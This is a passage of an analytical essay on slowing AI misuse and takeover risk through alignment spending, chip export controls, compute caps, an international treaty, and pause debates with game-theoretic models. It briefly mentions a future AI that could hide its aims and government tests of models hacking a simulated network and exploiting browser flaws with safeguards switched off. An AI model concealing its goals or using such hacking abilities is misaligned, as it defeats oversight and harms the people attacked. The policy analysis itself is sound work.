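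Another participant objected to Christiano's defence that other people would have developed feedback training anyway. If so, his work did no harm, but it can't have done much good either. The reply was that doing something sooner has value even if someone else would have done it later. That is fair, but the same reasoning applies to the harm, because selling AI sooner also matters. Any assumption that someone else would have done the work has to apply to both the harm and the benefit.

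Nielsen's argument has a similar difficulty. He says the market will nearly always supply enough alignment work, so one more researcher adds little safety. If so, that researcher also does little to accelerate AI. His argument is therefore stronger against alignment work as a whole than against a small increase in spending on it.

Cheaper safeguards reduce what companies pay, but his objection still applies, because a product whose filters add 1% to its running costs is easier to sell than one whose filters add 24%.

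### Other replies to Nielsen

Some readers in an online discussion of Nielsen's essay thought alignment could address the danger he describes. One suggested training AI systems not to develop technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. The reader argued that people have often foreseen such dangers early, and that a superintelligence should too. The training rule would work only if every developer adopted it, and Nielsen's main point is that some won't.

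Another reader argued that the defences Nielsen prefers also only delay the danger, whereas a superintelligence with the right goals could protect the world permanently. Someone replied that such a system would have to dissolve existing human institutions, which would resist. This person expected that the first superintelligence would in practice serve a government or a company.

Another commenter accepted much of the essay but still thought alignment was worthwhile, though no longer the top priority. The commenter thought few technologies outside biology could turn out to be recipes for ruin. If so, society could concentrate on defending against engineered diseases rather than prepare for every possible invention.

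Nielsen doesn't claim that his alternative is cheap. He writes that making the world outside the AI system safe has historically been "far more expensive, far slower" than working on the system, and that the market rewards it less. The American fire bill illustrates this. He argues against alignment on the grounds that it leaves the main danger in place, which could be true even if each month of delay cost very little.

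### Full and marginal cost

The cost per month of delay also depends on how much of the spending to count. Suppose developers spend 100 units on alignment, 90 of which they would have spent anyway to prevent takeover, and this delays misuse by four months.

full cost per month = 100 ÷ 4 = 25 units

marginal cost per month = (100 − 90) ÷ 4 = 2.5 units

The full cost is ten times the marginal cost, although both figures describe the same spending. The full cost is the right figure for judging whether alignment would be worth paying for if delaying misuse were its only benefit. A developer that already works on preventing takeover and is deciding whether to add safeguards against criminals would use the marginal cost.

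The lower figure is correct only if the 90 units would have produced no delay on their own. That is unlikely, because work on making models follow their developers' intentions also helps them refuse harmful requests. Any delay the 90 units would have produced must be subtracted from the four months.

| Delay from the 90 units alone | Delay added by the other 10 | Marginal cost per month |
|---|---|---|
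| 0 months | 4 months | 2.5 units |
| 2 months | 2 months | 5 units |
| 3 months | 1 month | 10 units |
| 3.6 months | 0.4 months | 25 units |

In the last row, the marginal cost is as high as the full cost because the work against takeover already provides nearly all the delay. A low marginal cost therefore requires safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, that do something the work against takeover doesn't.

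Commercial spending raises the same problem. If a company would train its model to refuse racist requests anyway, to keep its customers, that training isn't a cost of delaying misuse. But the company might not pay to stop a rare attack whose victims would never have been its customers. A government that wants more delay should therefore estimate the cost of adding the safeguards that companies leave out. It should treat compute limits the same way, since they too may serve several purposes, and comparing one policy's full cost with the other's marginal cost would bias the comparison against the first.

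## How much delay does limiting compute or access to models buy?

Safeguards work only on models whose developers add them. Limits on compute take effect earlier, because a developer without enough chips can't train a dangerous model. These limits can delay a careless company or a hostile government as well as a criminal. The length of the delay depends mainly on how quickly AI research reduces the compute needed for a given ability.

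### Why governments can count chips

Governments can count AI chips because few companies make the best ones and most of these chips end up in large data centres. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks governments would find it much easier to track new chips than to find those already sold. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. He doesn't expect a simpler way of making chips to appear soon, since new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

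Training a model also takes far more chips than running it, which makes training easier to police. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. They also couldn't prove to a rival that they had deleted every copy, because the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte.

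### Export controls and cloud customers

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and added more restrictions in 2023 and 2024. The rules set performance thresholds for chips and cover chipmaking equipment, including ASML's most advanced lithography machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies several controls that the rules assume but don't provide. Officials can't verify what a buyer does with a chip after the sale, or reliably detect shipments that reach China through a third country. A barred company may also link many weaker chips together or rent computing power from a cloud provider.

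To control chip rentals, governments could require cloud providers to identify their customers and turn away those on a government list. US officials have proposed such rules. The checks should work best for large training runs, because few customers rent thousands of chips at once. A terrorist who rents eight chips to run an open-weight model would be hard to distinguish from a small business.

### Caps on training and the MIRI treaty

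A cap on training runs also limits companies that can buy as many chips as they like. In Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), chips would send usage data to an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved.

MIRI's governance team has drafted the most detailed version. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these limits:

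| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would use supply records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers to find existing chips. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the data centres. People could keep using today's AI models. Countries outside the coalition would face export controls, and the coalition could impose sanctions or take stronger action against anyone who tried to build superintelligence.

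The treaty would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable, because a compute cap alone would soon lose its effect. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the compute the treaty would allow, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model under the limit after about 19 months. If it fell twentyfold a year, the wait would be seven months. Barnett likewise thinks governments would probably have to restrict some research to delay AI progress by more than a few months. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could check compliance partly by interviewing researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

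The delay depends as much on which countries join as on the size of the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These are rough estimates of the time needed to match today's best models. They don't include the further time needed to reach superintelligence, which the treaty mainly aims to prevent.

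### Restricting finished models

Governments can restrict a finished model much faster than they can build an inspection system. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. The stated concern was hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

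An access limit of this kind delays a malicious user only until he can get a comparable model elsewhere. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model whose weights Moonshot planned to release within days. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the strongest closed models took over a simulated company network in six or seven attempts out of ten, while Kimi K3 succeeded once. Kimi K3 was much less reliable, but a criminal who can keep trying may need only one success.

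The gap was wider on a harder task. The testers gave the models 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The most capable closed models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, and Kimi K3 managed none. Restricting the closed models would therefore still have kept a valuable ability from hackers. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what those models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

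Limiting access to closed models delays misuse only if their safeguards would have failed before an open-weight equivalent arrived. It also prevents people who can't query a model from using its answers to train a copy.

### Slowing the frontier or denying an ability

Toner distinguishes two aims that a limit might have. A frontier target covers whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, and the aim might be to reduce the number of companies that can build them. A fixed-capability target covers one ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, in any system that has it. The two aims need different policies because the cost of training the best model rises each year, while the cost of reproducing any particular ability falls.

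Toner compares trying to restrict access to a fixed level of AI capability to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks export controls could realistically limit who builds clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

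Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10,000 chips today, and the MIRI treaty leaves clusters of 16 unmonitored. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, 16 chips will be enough in about six years, or in about two if it falls twentyfold a year. The coalition would then have to monitor smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

Toner favours limited efforts to delay when an ability becomes widely available, provided that society uses the time to prepare. Some people have told her that the frontier is what matters even for misuse, because defenders with the best model can counter attackers with an older one. She thinks this defence will sometimes work, but not well enough to rely on.

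Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why falling costs don't simply let everyone catch up. Money buys computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

performance = algorithmic efficiency (operations), where operations = hardware price performance (money spent)

The AI performance that a given amount of money buys improves over time, which has two effects. The access effect lets people reach an old level of performance for less money. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5. The performance effect lets people reach a higher level for the same money. A large company therefore gets a new ability first, followed by smaller companies and then individuals, and by then the large company has more advanced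 abilities.

Governments can therefore expect most new dangers to appear first at the few companies that spend the most, and can concentrate their oversight there. Pilz and colleagues think this would address the most severe risks for a time. These companies' lead is less useful where better performance stops helping, or where attack is much easier than defence, as may be true in biology. Some dangerous tools also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a hundredth of the level at which the MIRI treaty would begin monitoring.

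### From a cut in compute to a delay

A simple model shows how long a cut in compute might hold a developer back. Suppose an ability takes C units of compute to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it is C ÷ gᵗ. A developer with B units can train the model once the requirement has fallen to B:

wait without limits = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If limits cut the developer's compute by a factor of R, it has only B ÷ R units:

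wait with limits = ln(R × C ÷ B) ÷ ln g

Subtracting the first wait from the second leaves

delay = ln R ÷ ln g

For example, suppose the ability takes 100 units of compute, the developer has 20, and the requirement falls threefold a year. Without limits, the developer would wait about 1.5 years. After a tenfold cut, it has 2 units and would wait about 3.6 years, so the cut delays it by 2.1 years. The same cut causes a delay of 1.3 years if the requirement falls sixfold a year, and 0.8 years if it falls sixteenfold.

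| Cut in compute | Delay at g = 3 | Delay at g = 6 | Delay at g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10-fold | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 100-fold | 50 months | 31 months | 20 months |

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the cut, doubling the delay means squaring the factor by which compute is cut. Taking 99% of a developer's chips (a hundredfold cut) delays it only twice as long as taking 90% (a tenfold cut). The formula also assumes that the developer has no compute to spare. If it had 200 units when it needed 100, a tenfold cut would leave it with 20 and delay it by 1.5 years instead of 2.1.

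### How fast does efficiency improve?

The most widely cited estimate of g comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed to predict text to a given standard halved about every eight months. That makes g about 2.8, usually rounded to 3. Their 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar range, 2 to 6.

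People now want models to do more than predict text, and the estimate leaves out later training, such as training to reason through a problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they measured how much compute alone raised the score within families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share the same methods but differ in compute. They attributed the rest of the improvement across the industry to better methods and data. Their central estimate was about 6, but the Llama 2 family gave 4 and the Llama 3.1 family gave 20, a difference they couldn't explain.

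MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed for an ability that some model already has, which is closer to what matters for misuse. For each level of ability, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median level gave a g of 16, and a weighted average gave nearly 60. Results for single levels ranged from about 2 to almost 30,000 because some lines were fitted to very few models.

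In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic took that spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, had produced the high figures. A new calculation without them lowered the average to 44× per year and left the median at 16×, and the critic dropped that suspicion. Other doubts remained, since developers may train newer models to do well on benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more when they run. Even so, the critic agreed that 3× per year was too low for catch-up progress.

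Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and reports that the error bars on existing estimates run from 1.1 to 300.

| Estimate | g | Range | Delay from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.8–5.3 | 2.1 years (1.4–3.9) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1–50 | 1.3 years (0.6 to no limit) |
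| Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 | 1.0 years (0.6–3.3) |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20 | 2–200 | 0.8 years (0.4–3.3) |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since some are confidence intervals and others are personal judgments. The catch-up figures fit a criminal or a lagging company trying to reproduce an ability, because they can learn from the models that already have it. The lower figures are a better guide to how long a cap would postpone an ability that no model has yet.

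Small developers may also gain less from new methods than large developers do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the past gains to two changes, a new model design called the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more at larger scales. Together, all the methods tested improved efficiency about eightfold in very small training runs, while the projected gain at the scale of leading models in 2023 is more than 20,000-fold. This projection extends far beyond the scale of the experiments behind it. If it holds, a developer whose compute is severely cut would also benefit less from better algorithms, so the delay would be longer than the formula gives.

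### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the developer's budget as fixed. If its compute grows by a factor of h each year, with or without the limits, the delay becomes

delay = ln R ÷ (ln g + ln h)

The compute that a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). At g = 3, that growth alone means a tenfold cut causes a delay of 1.7 years instead of 2.1. If a developer's compute grew fivefold a year, as it has for the largest training runs, the same cut would delay the developer by only about ten months.

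Smuggling reduces R. Suppose export controls leave a company with 10% of the chips it would have bought, and smugglers supply another 15%. The company then has 25%, so the cut is fourfold instead of tenfold, and the delay at g = 3 falls to 1.3 years. Smuggled chips also leave few records for inspectors to follow. Barnett adds that developers might learn to spread one training run across many small clusters, each within the rules.

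Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, can undo a large cut in compute at once. The Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% of the compute to train. A saving of that size would more than make up for a tenfold cut. The catch-up estimates already include some of this effect. Distillation requires access to a stronger model, so restricting access to the best models can make chip limits last longer. If somebody steals or publishes a model's weights, people who obtain them can use the model without training a copy.

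Algorithmic progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues report an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery during a chip embargo could come with little warning and would erase nearly two years of delay at g = 3.

Limiting the compute used to run models can also hinder misuse, but it affects some kinds more than others. The extortionist needs one copy of a model for a few days, so limits on chips would hardly affect him once he had the weights. A government that wanted AI to read every citizen's messages would need enough chips to run many copies constantly, so a shortage could restrict its surveillance even if it had an excellent model.

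The delay from a cap on the largest training runs grows over time. If training compute would otherwise rise fivefold a year and governments freeze it at today's level, progress comes only from better methods. An ability that would have arrived in two years then arrives in about five at g = 3, or just under four at g = 6. The cap delays everyone, so it may leave the buffer unchanged, and it works only while everyone complies.

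### Have chip controls slowed China?

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the American controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, and describes how Chinese companies adapted. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip developed for the Chinese market to comply with the controls, and worked to get more out of each chip.

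Belfield, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, regards the controls as the start of an unofficial nonproliferation regime for the best chips. But DeepSeek's success suggests that the regime has so far been leaky, and that scarcity may have pushed Chinese engineers to improve efficiency sooner. Neither view includes an estimate of how advanced Chinese developers would be if they could have bought any chip they wanted.

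The present gap sets a rough upper bound on the delay from the controls. Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company around six months behind in 2025. If Chinese developers would at best have drawn level without the controls, the controls had delayed them by six months at most. By the formula, a cut in compute of only 1.7-fold at g = 3, or 4.5-fold at g = 20, would produce that much delay. The true cut may have been larger, with copying and rented chips making up some of the difference.

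The effect could increase. If the compute used in American training runs grew fivefold a year and that used in Chinese ones grew threefold, the ratio between them would grow by two-thirds every year. A lag in months also doesn't measure how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run.

The controls affect criminals outside China because Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models. Anything that slows Moonshot or Z.ai also delays criminals' access to a downloadable model that matches the best closed model but lacks its safeguards. The controls may therefore account for part of the four to seven months that criminals now wait for open-weight models to match the best closed models at hacking. They could account for a longer delay only if Chinese developers would otherwise have taken the lead.

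## What does limiting compute cost?

Inspectors and customer checks cost money, but compute limits have larger drawbacks. People wait longer for the benefits of the AI that would otherwise have been built. Whoever enforces the limits gains power, safety researchers may have to work with weaker models, and countries that ignore the limits may catch up. Strict limits have larger drawbacks than mild ones, so a ban on selling certain chips to one country could do fairly little harm even if a worldwide halt would be ruinous.

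### Postponed benefits

Suppose future AI models would eventually add $1.2 trillion a year to the world's income (an invented figure). If a limit on compute delays the whole rise by a month, the world loses about $100 billion, which is one month of the added income at its final level. The loss is the same even if the rise takes decades, because every stage comes a month late and the losses add up. Discounting future income would lower this estimate. The estimate excludes the benefits of existing models because they would stay in use under a cap on training.

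Limiting compute also postpones benefits that would save lives. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that societies have held back out of caution, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and vaccines against strep A. The US drug regulator banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace uses these cases to show that restraint is ordinary. The vaccine case also shows that restraint can lead to many deaths, although nobody knows how soon a vaccine would have worked.

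Superintelligence might greatly lengthen human life, so a delay could mean that people alive today die just before it could have saved them. In March 2026 Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, discussed this problem in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He describes a 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom that counts only the interests of people now alive. Each year of waiting exposes them to the ordinary risk of death, but it may also make superintelligence less likely to kill everyone. Roughly, another year's wait is worthwhile if

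fall in the risk from superintelligence during the year > risk of dying during the year

The case for delay depends much more on how fast the risk falls than on how high it starts. Even if superintelligence built today had a 99% chance of killing everyone, waiting would help only while that chance kept falling. Bostrom concludes that people now alive should want a delay of a few years at most.

Bostrom puts the yearly risk of death at 2.5%, because people have about 40 years left on average. Carlsmith thinks this is too high and uses 0.75%, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Carlsmith's figure suits a short delay better, because most people who have 40 years left won't die in the next three years. He also assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

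The choice of figure makes a large difference. Suppose safety research would reduce the risk from superintelligence by 3 percentage points in the first year, then by 2, 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 points over the following five years.

| Risk while waiting | Yearly rate | Worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| Death of people now alive (Bostrom) | 2.5% | 1 year |
| Death of people now alive (Carlsmith) | 0.75% | 3 years |
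| Existential catastrophe without AI (Carlsmith) | 0.1% | 5 years |

Carlsmith gives a lot of weight to future generations, so he thinks at least a few years of delay would be worthwhile if governments could start and stop it at the right moments. But he criticises advocates who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety, because the other risks continue in the meantime.

Misuse could raise those other risks. Carlsmith notes that the danger of a biological catastrophe may grow as AI gives more people the relevant skills, and that defences may not keep up. A limit on training wouldn't remove open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but it could stop new ones from adding to the danger, which would make waiting less risky.

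### Who controls the chips?

Strict limits on compute, though meant to delay misuse, could help someone seize power permanently. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that whoever controlled the world's supply of compute would have great power, because the controls would have to be severe and so much depends on chips. When democracies are weakening, a leader could use that power to stay in office for good. The result might be worse than extinction if it brought vast suffering.

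thedavidsj argues that monitoring AI chips would intrude on their users in a way that monitoring uranium does not. Advocates of controls often compare the two, since governments already monitor uranium without oppressing anyone. But uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch the power stations without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, so inspectors who want to know whether a chip is being used for something dangerous have to look at what its user is doing. thedavidsj, who had a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to catch only the dangerous uses and concluded that there probably isn't one.

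The treaty drafted by MIRI's governance team partly answers this objection, because it exempts anyone with 16 or fewer H100 chips. Most people and small businesses would never face inspection. But the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved, unless the coalition stopped algorithmic research. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be sure that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms would be much more frightening than controls on chips.

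The form of a limit determines how much power it concentrates. thedavidsj accepts some export controls and some rules that make cloud companies identify their customers. Carlsmith is also fairly relaxed about national regulators, since a body that approves AI models doesn't have to own any, just as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building them. He worries more about plans that merge all advanced AI work into one project, or that rely on one country's military supremacy to restrain other countries. No neutral body has authority over the great powers, so the enforcer would probably also control the most advanced AI.

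Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises an online debate about pausing AI, in which estimates of the risk of tyranny from a pause differed widely. One opponent of a pause put that risk at 30–40% if a global pause succeeded, and the risk of catastrophe from failed alignment at only 1–2%. On those figures, even a pause that eliminated the alignment risk would create at least fifteen times as much risk as it removed. For someone who thinks a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 50% to 10%, the same chance of tyranny would roughly cancel the gain.

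Another participant objected that the estimate lumped together very different arrangements. A world body with its own armed forces might well become tyrannical, but an ordinary treaty with inspections is much less likely to. Treaties have mostly contained nuclear weapons without producing a world dictatorship. Chips are harder to contain than uranium, for the reasons thedavidsj gives, so the nuclear record is only modestly reassuring. Ordinary AI development can also concentrate power in a company or government that gets far ahead. Carlsmith therefore leaves open whether limits would raise or lower this danger overall. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date.

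### Stalled research and sudden jumps

The opponent of a pause also argued that it would damage alignment research. Researchers make progress by testing an idea on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. During a pause they could test ideas only on existing models, then GPT-4 or weaker. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study, and the opponent thinks their theories were of little use and sometimes misleading.

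That history is a weak guide to a pause that began now. Researchers would have far more capable models to study than they had before 2020, and those models still have faults that nobody knows how to remove completely. Some results from smaller models also carry over to larger ones, as the methods found by Chen and colleagues' AI agents did. But a future system that could hide its aims might behave unlike any model available during the pause, so research on those weaker models might miss the main problem.

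AI ability could also jump suddenly when a pause ends, because chips and algorithms may keep improving while a cap holds training back. Writers on AI policy call this stored-up progress an overhang. The opponent assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so chips would improve 16-fold during a ten-year pause.

For a shorter pause, the stored-up improvement in algorithms matters more. Over three years, chips would improve about 2.3-fold at that rate. If the compute needed for a given ability also fell threefold a year, the two together would make the same money go about 62 times as far:

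2.3 × 3 × 3 × 3 ≈ 62

Developers would probably still be behind where they would have been without the cap, since without it they would also have spent more on each training run. The harm comes from the suddenness, because defenders might face several new kinds of attack within months instead of one at a time, and each buffer would be less useful to them.

Governments could lift the cap in stages, though the opponent doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule. Governments could also shrink the overhang by restricting chip production and research. Harpaz's proposed halt on new chips for training clusters and Krueger's plan to dismantle the factories would both do this for hardware. But these plans cost more, and the factories also make chips for products unrelated to dangerous AI.

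Grace mentions a related view that faster progress now leads to smoother progress later, which she thinks is plausible but could easily be wrong. She also says that regulators don't need to understand AI to slow it, because poorly designed rules often slow industries. That may be true, but such rules would also slow medical research and defensive software, so they could be easy to pass and still do a lot of harm for each month of delay.

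### Losing ground to rivals

If only some countries limit compute, the others can catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. The opponent in the pause debate expected the least cautious researchers to move to countries without limits or work for them remotely. National limits may also restrict companies that take safety seriously more than those that dismiss the danger.

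Carlsmith concedes that limits could help authoritarian countries overtake democracies, and thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too unwilling to admit it. An agreement could in principle keep every country in its current position, but it would be hard to design one that also allows safe development.

A national regulator can examine a company's secret methods, approve its next model and keep the secrets from its competitors, but an international body would have staff from rival countries. If the United States showed them its methods to prove that a new model was safe, it would have to assume that China would soon have those methods too. Any secret project elsewhere could use them with whatever chips it had hidden, which would shorten the pause. The leading country would in effect give up its lead in algorithms as well as accept limits on its chips. An agreement that banned all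 further development would avoid this, but then nobody would benefit from models that had become safe.

Grace argues that having a rival doesn't rule out slowing down. She says people who ask what "we" should do often mean only a small part of the world, such as the United States or the AI safety community, and overlook what others could do. If the Americans would slow down were it not for China, she argues, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. She also points out that countries with very different cultures have limited some technologies without any treaty. For example, none has seriously pursued human cloning, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

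She also built a simple model of two competitors who divide their effort between speed and safety. In one of her examples:

- Misaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a further 7% chance of fixing a mediocre future in place.
- The rival puts all its effort into speed and would use a successful AGI somewhat less wisely.
- A competitor that puts all its effort into safety is certain to lose the race, but its work makes the rival half as safe as full effort by the rival would.

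In the model, the cautious side should put everything into safety, because a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe victory for either side. Many people would expect racing to be better here, since the danger is small and the rival is worse. The model's result depends on the rival using the safety research, which it might not do if the work slowed it down. Grace says her models are probably not very good, but thinks they are better than the intuitions behind racing.

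### Race or stag hunt?

People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Grace illustrates this with an arms race. Building weapons costs 1 unit, and a side with more weapons than the other takes the 10 units the other owns. If only one side builds, it gains 9 and the other loses 10. If both build, each loses 1, so building is always the better move.

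She then supposes that building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, which costs each side its ten units. One side's average results are as follows:

| | Other side holds back | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

Each side's best move is to copy the other when p, the probability that building destroys everything, is between 45% and 90%. If the other side holds back, building brings 9 − 20p on average, which is worse than holding back once p exceeds 45%. If the other side builds, building too brings −1 − 10p, which is better than the −10 from holding back as long as p is below 90%. Below 45%, the game is an arms race, and above 90%, nobody should build even if the other side does. The exact thresholds mean little, because Grace made up the payoffs, and extinction is far more than ten times as bad as the expense of building an AI system.

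Between those thresholds the game is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter alone can catch only a hare, so each wants to hunt the stag if the other will. Carlsmith describes a similar choice between two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and otherwise the outcome is better than a world the rival leads but worse than one your country leads.

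He doesn't say how good each world would be, so working out the best move requires some assumptions. Suppose that, to your country, extinction is worth 0, a world the rival leads is worth 0.5, a shared world is worth 0.75, and a world your country leads is worth 1. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Your country holds back** | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.68 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
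| **Your country rushes** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.50 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.35 |

Your country should rush if the rival does, since 0.35 is more than 0.20. If the rival holds back, your country should too, because rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction for too little gain. If the rival sees its choice the same way, neither country has a reason to break a pause that the other is keeping.

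With these values, your country should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. Inspections can therefore be useful even if they leave considerable doubt. Carlsmith stresses that expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If each government announces that the other will certainly cheat, both will rush, even though both were willing to wait.

The result changes if your country thinks a world led by the rival would be as bad as extinction, as it might if it fears permanent authoritarian rule. That world is then worth 0, and a shared world, halfway between that and a world your country leads, is worth 0.5. If both countries hold back, yours gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, less than the 0.50 it gets from rushing alone. It would therefore rush whatever the rival did, even though it gets only 0.25 if both rush. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, and only an enforced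 agreement would prevent the race.

A government that doubts the danger will also rush. If it thinks building first carries a 20% risk of extinction, it values rushing alone at 0.80 and mutual restraint at only 0.68. Carlsmith adds that a government that sees no danger at all might not even want an agreement that slowed everyone down.

But if two rushed projects are more dangerous than one, holding back can be the best choice whatever the rival does. Suppose both countries finish, and humanity survives only if both systems are safe. If failures in the two projects are independent, the chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. With the original values, rushing alongside the rival is worth 0.15, less than the 0.20 from letting the rival rush alone.

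All these calculations concern the risk of losing control of AI. A government that worries only about terrorists has much less reason to limit compute, because it can hope to use a more advanced model for defence. Governments are therefore more likely to agree on limits because they share a fear of AI takeover, and the delay in misuse would be a side effect.

### Why not give up on alignment?

Carlsmith wants governments to be able to slow AI down if the evidence shows that safety requires it, which he calls "building the brakes". Within a country, he would ban a company from taking a potentially dangerous step until a neutral party had certified that it met clear safety standards. Companies would have to make a case at least as detailed as the ones nuclear power station operators make now. A company with a lead could also use some of that lead to work on safety without waiting for anyone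 else, but it would gain no more time than the length of its lead.

He thinks a large coalition of countries that controlled compute could be reasonably confident that nobody would build world-ending AI for at least a few years. He doubts a pause could last decades, because algorithms would improve in secret and governments would change their minds. He would rather have standards that apply again at each new level of ability than one long pause followed by a return to racing.

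*Pause For Thought* describes a similar proposal by David Manheim, a participant in the pause debate. A regulator would approve small models quickly and test the most advanced ones for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or spreading copies of themselves. Countries could pause only until the regulator was ready, and restrict chip exports only to countries that refused to cooperate. This would cost much less than an indefinite halt but would delay misuse less.

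Carlsmith thinks strict limits may be possible even though they now lack political support. He cites an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares: in the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. Governments might make a comparable effort if they saw superintelligence as an equal threat. But they might also design the limits badly, which could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

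Grace thinks even a short delay could be valuable. Each year adds eight billion person-years, and only a tiny fraction of them has to go into useful work. Public opinion and relations between countries can also change quickly, so people who gain one year may be able to gain more.

Some advocates of a ban want safety researchers to stop working on alignment and campaign for the ban instead. Yudkowsky and Soares think people aren't yet clever enough to solve alignment, and would use the time gained by a ban to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it depends on changing biological brains, and he doubts that a pause would last that long. He thinks AI systems that do alignment research could be ready much sooner, and that any limits should therefore leave them enough computing power to work.

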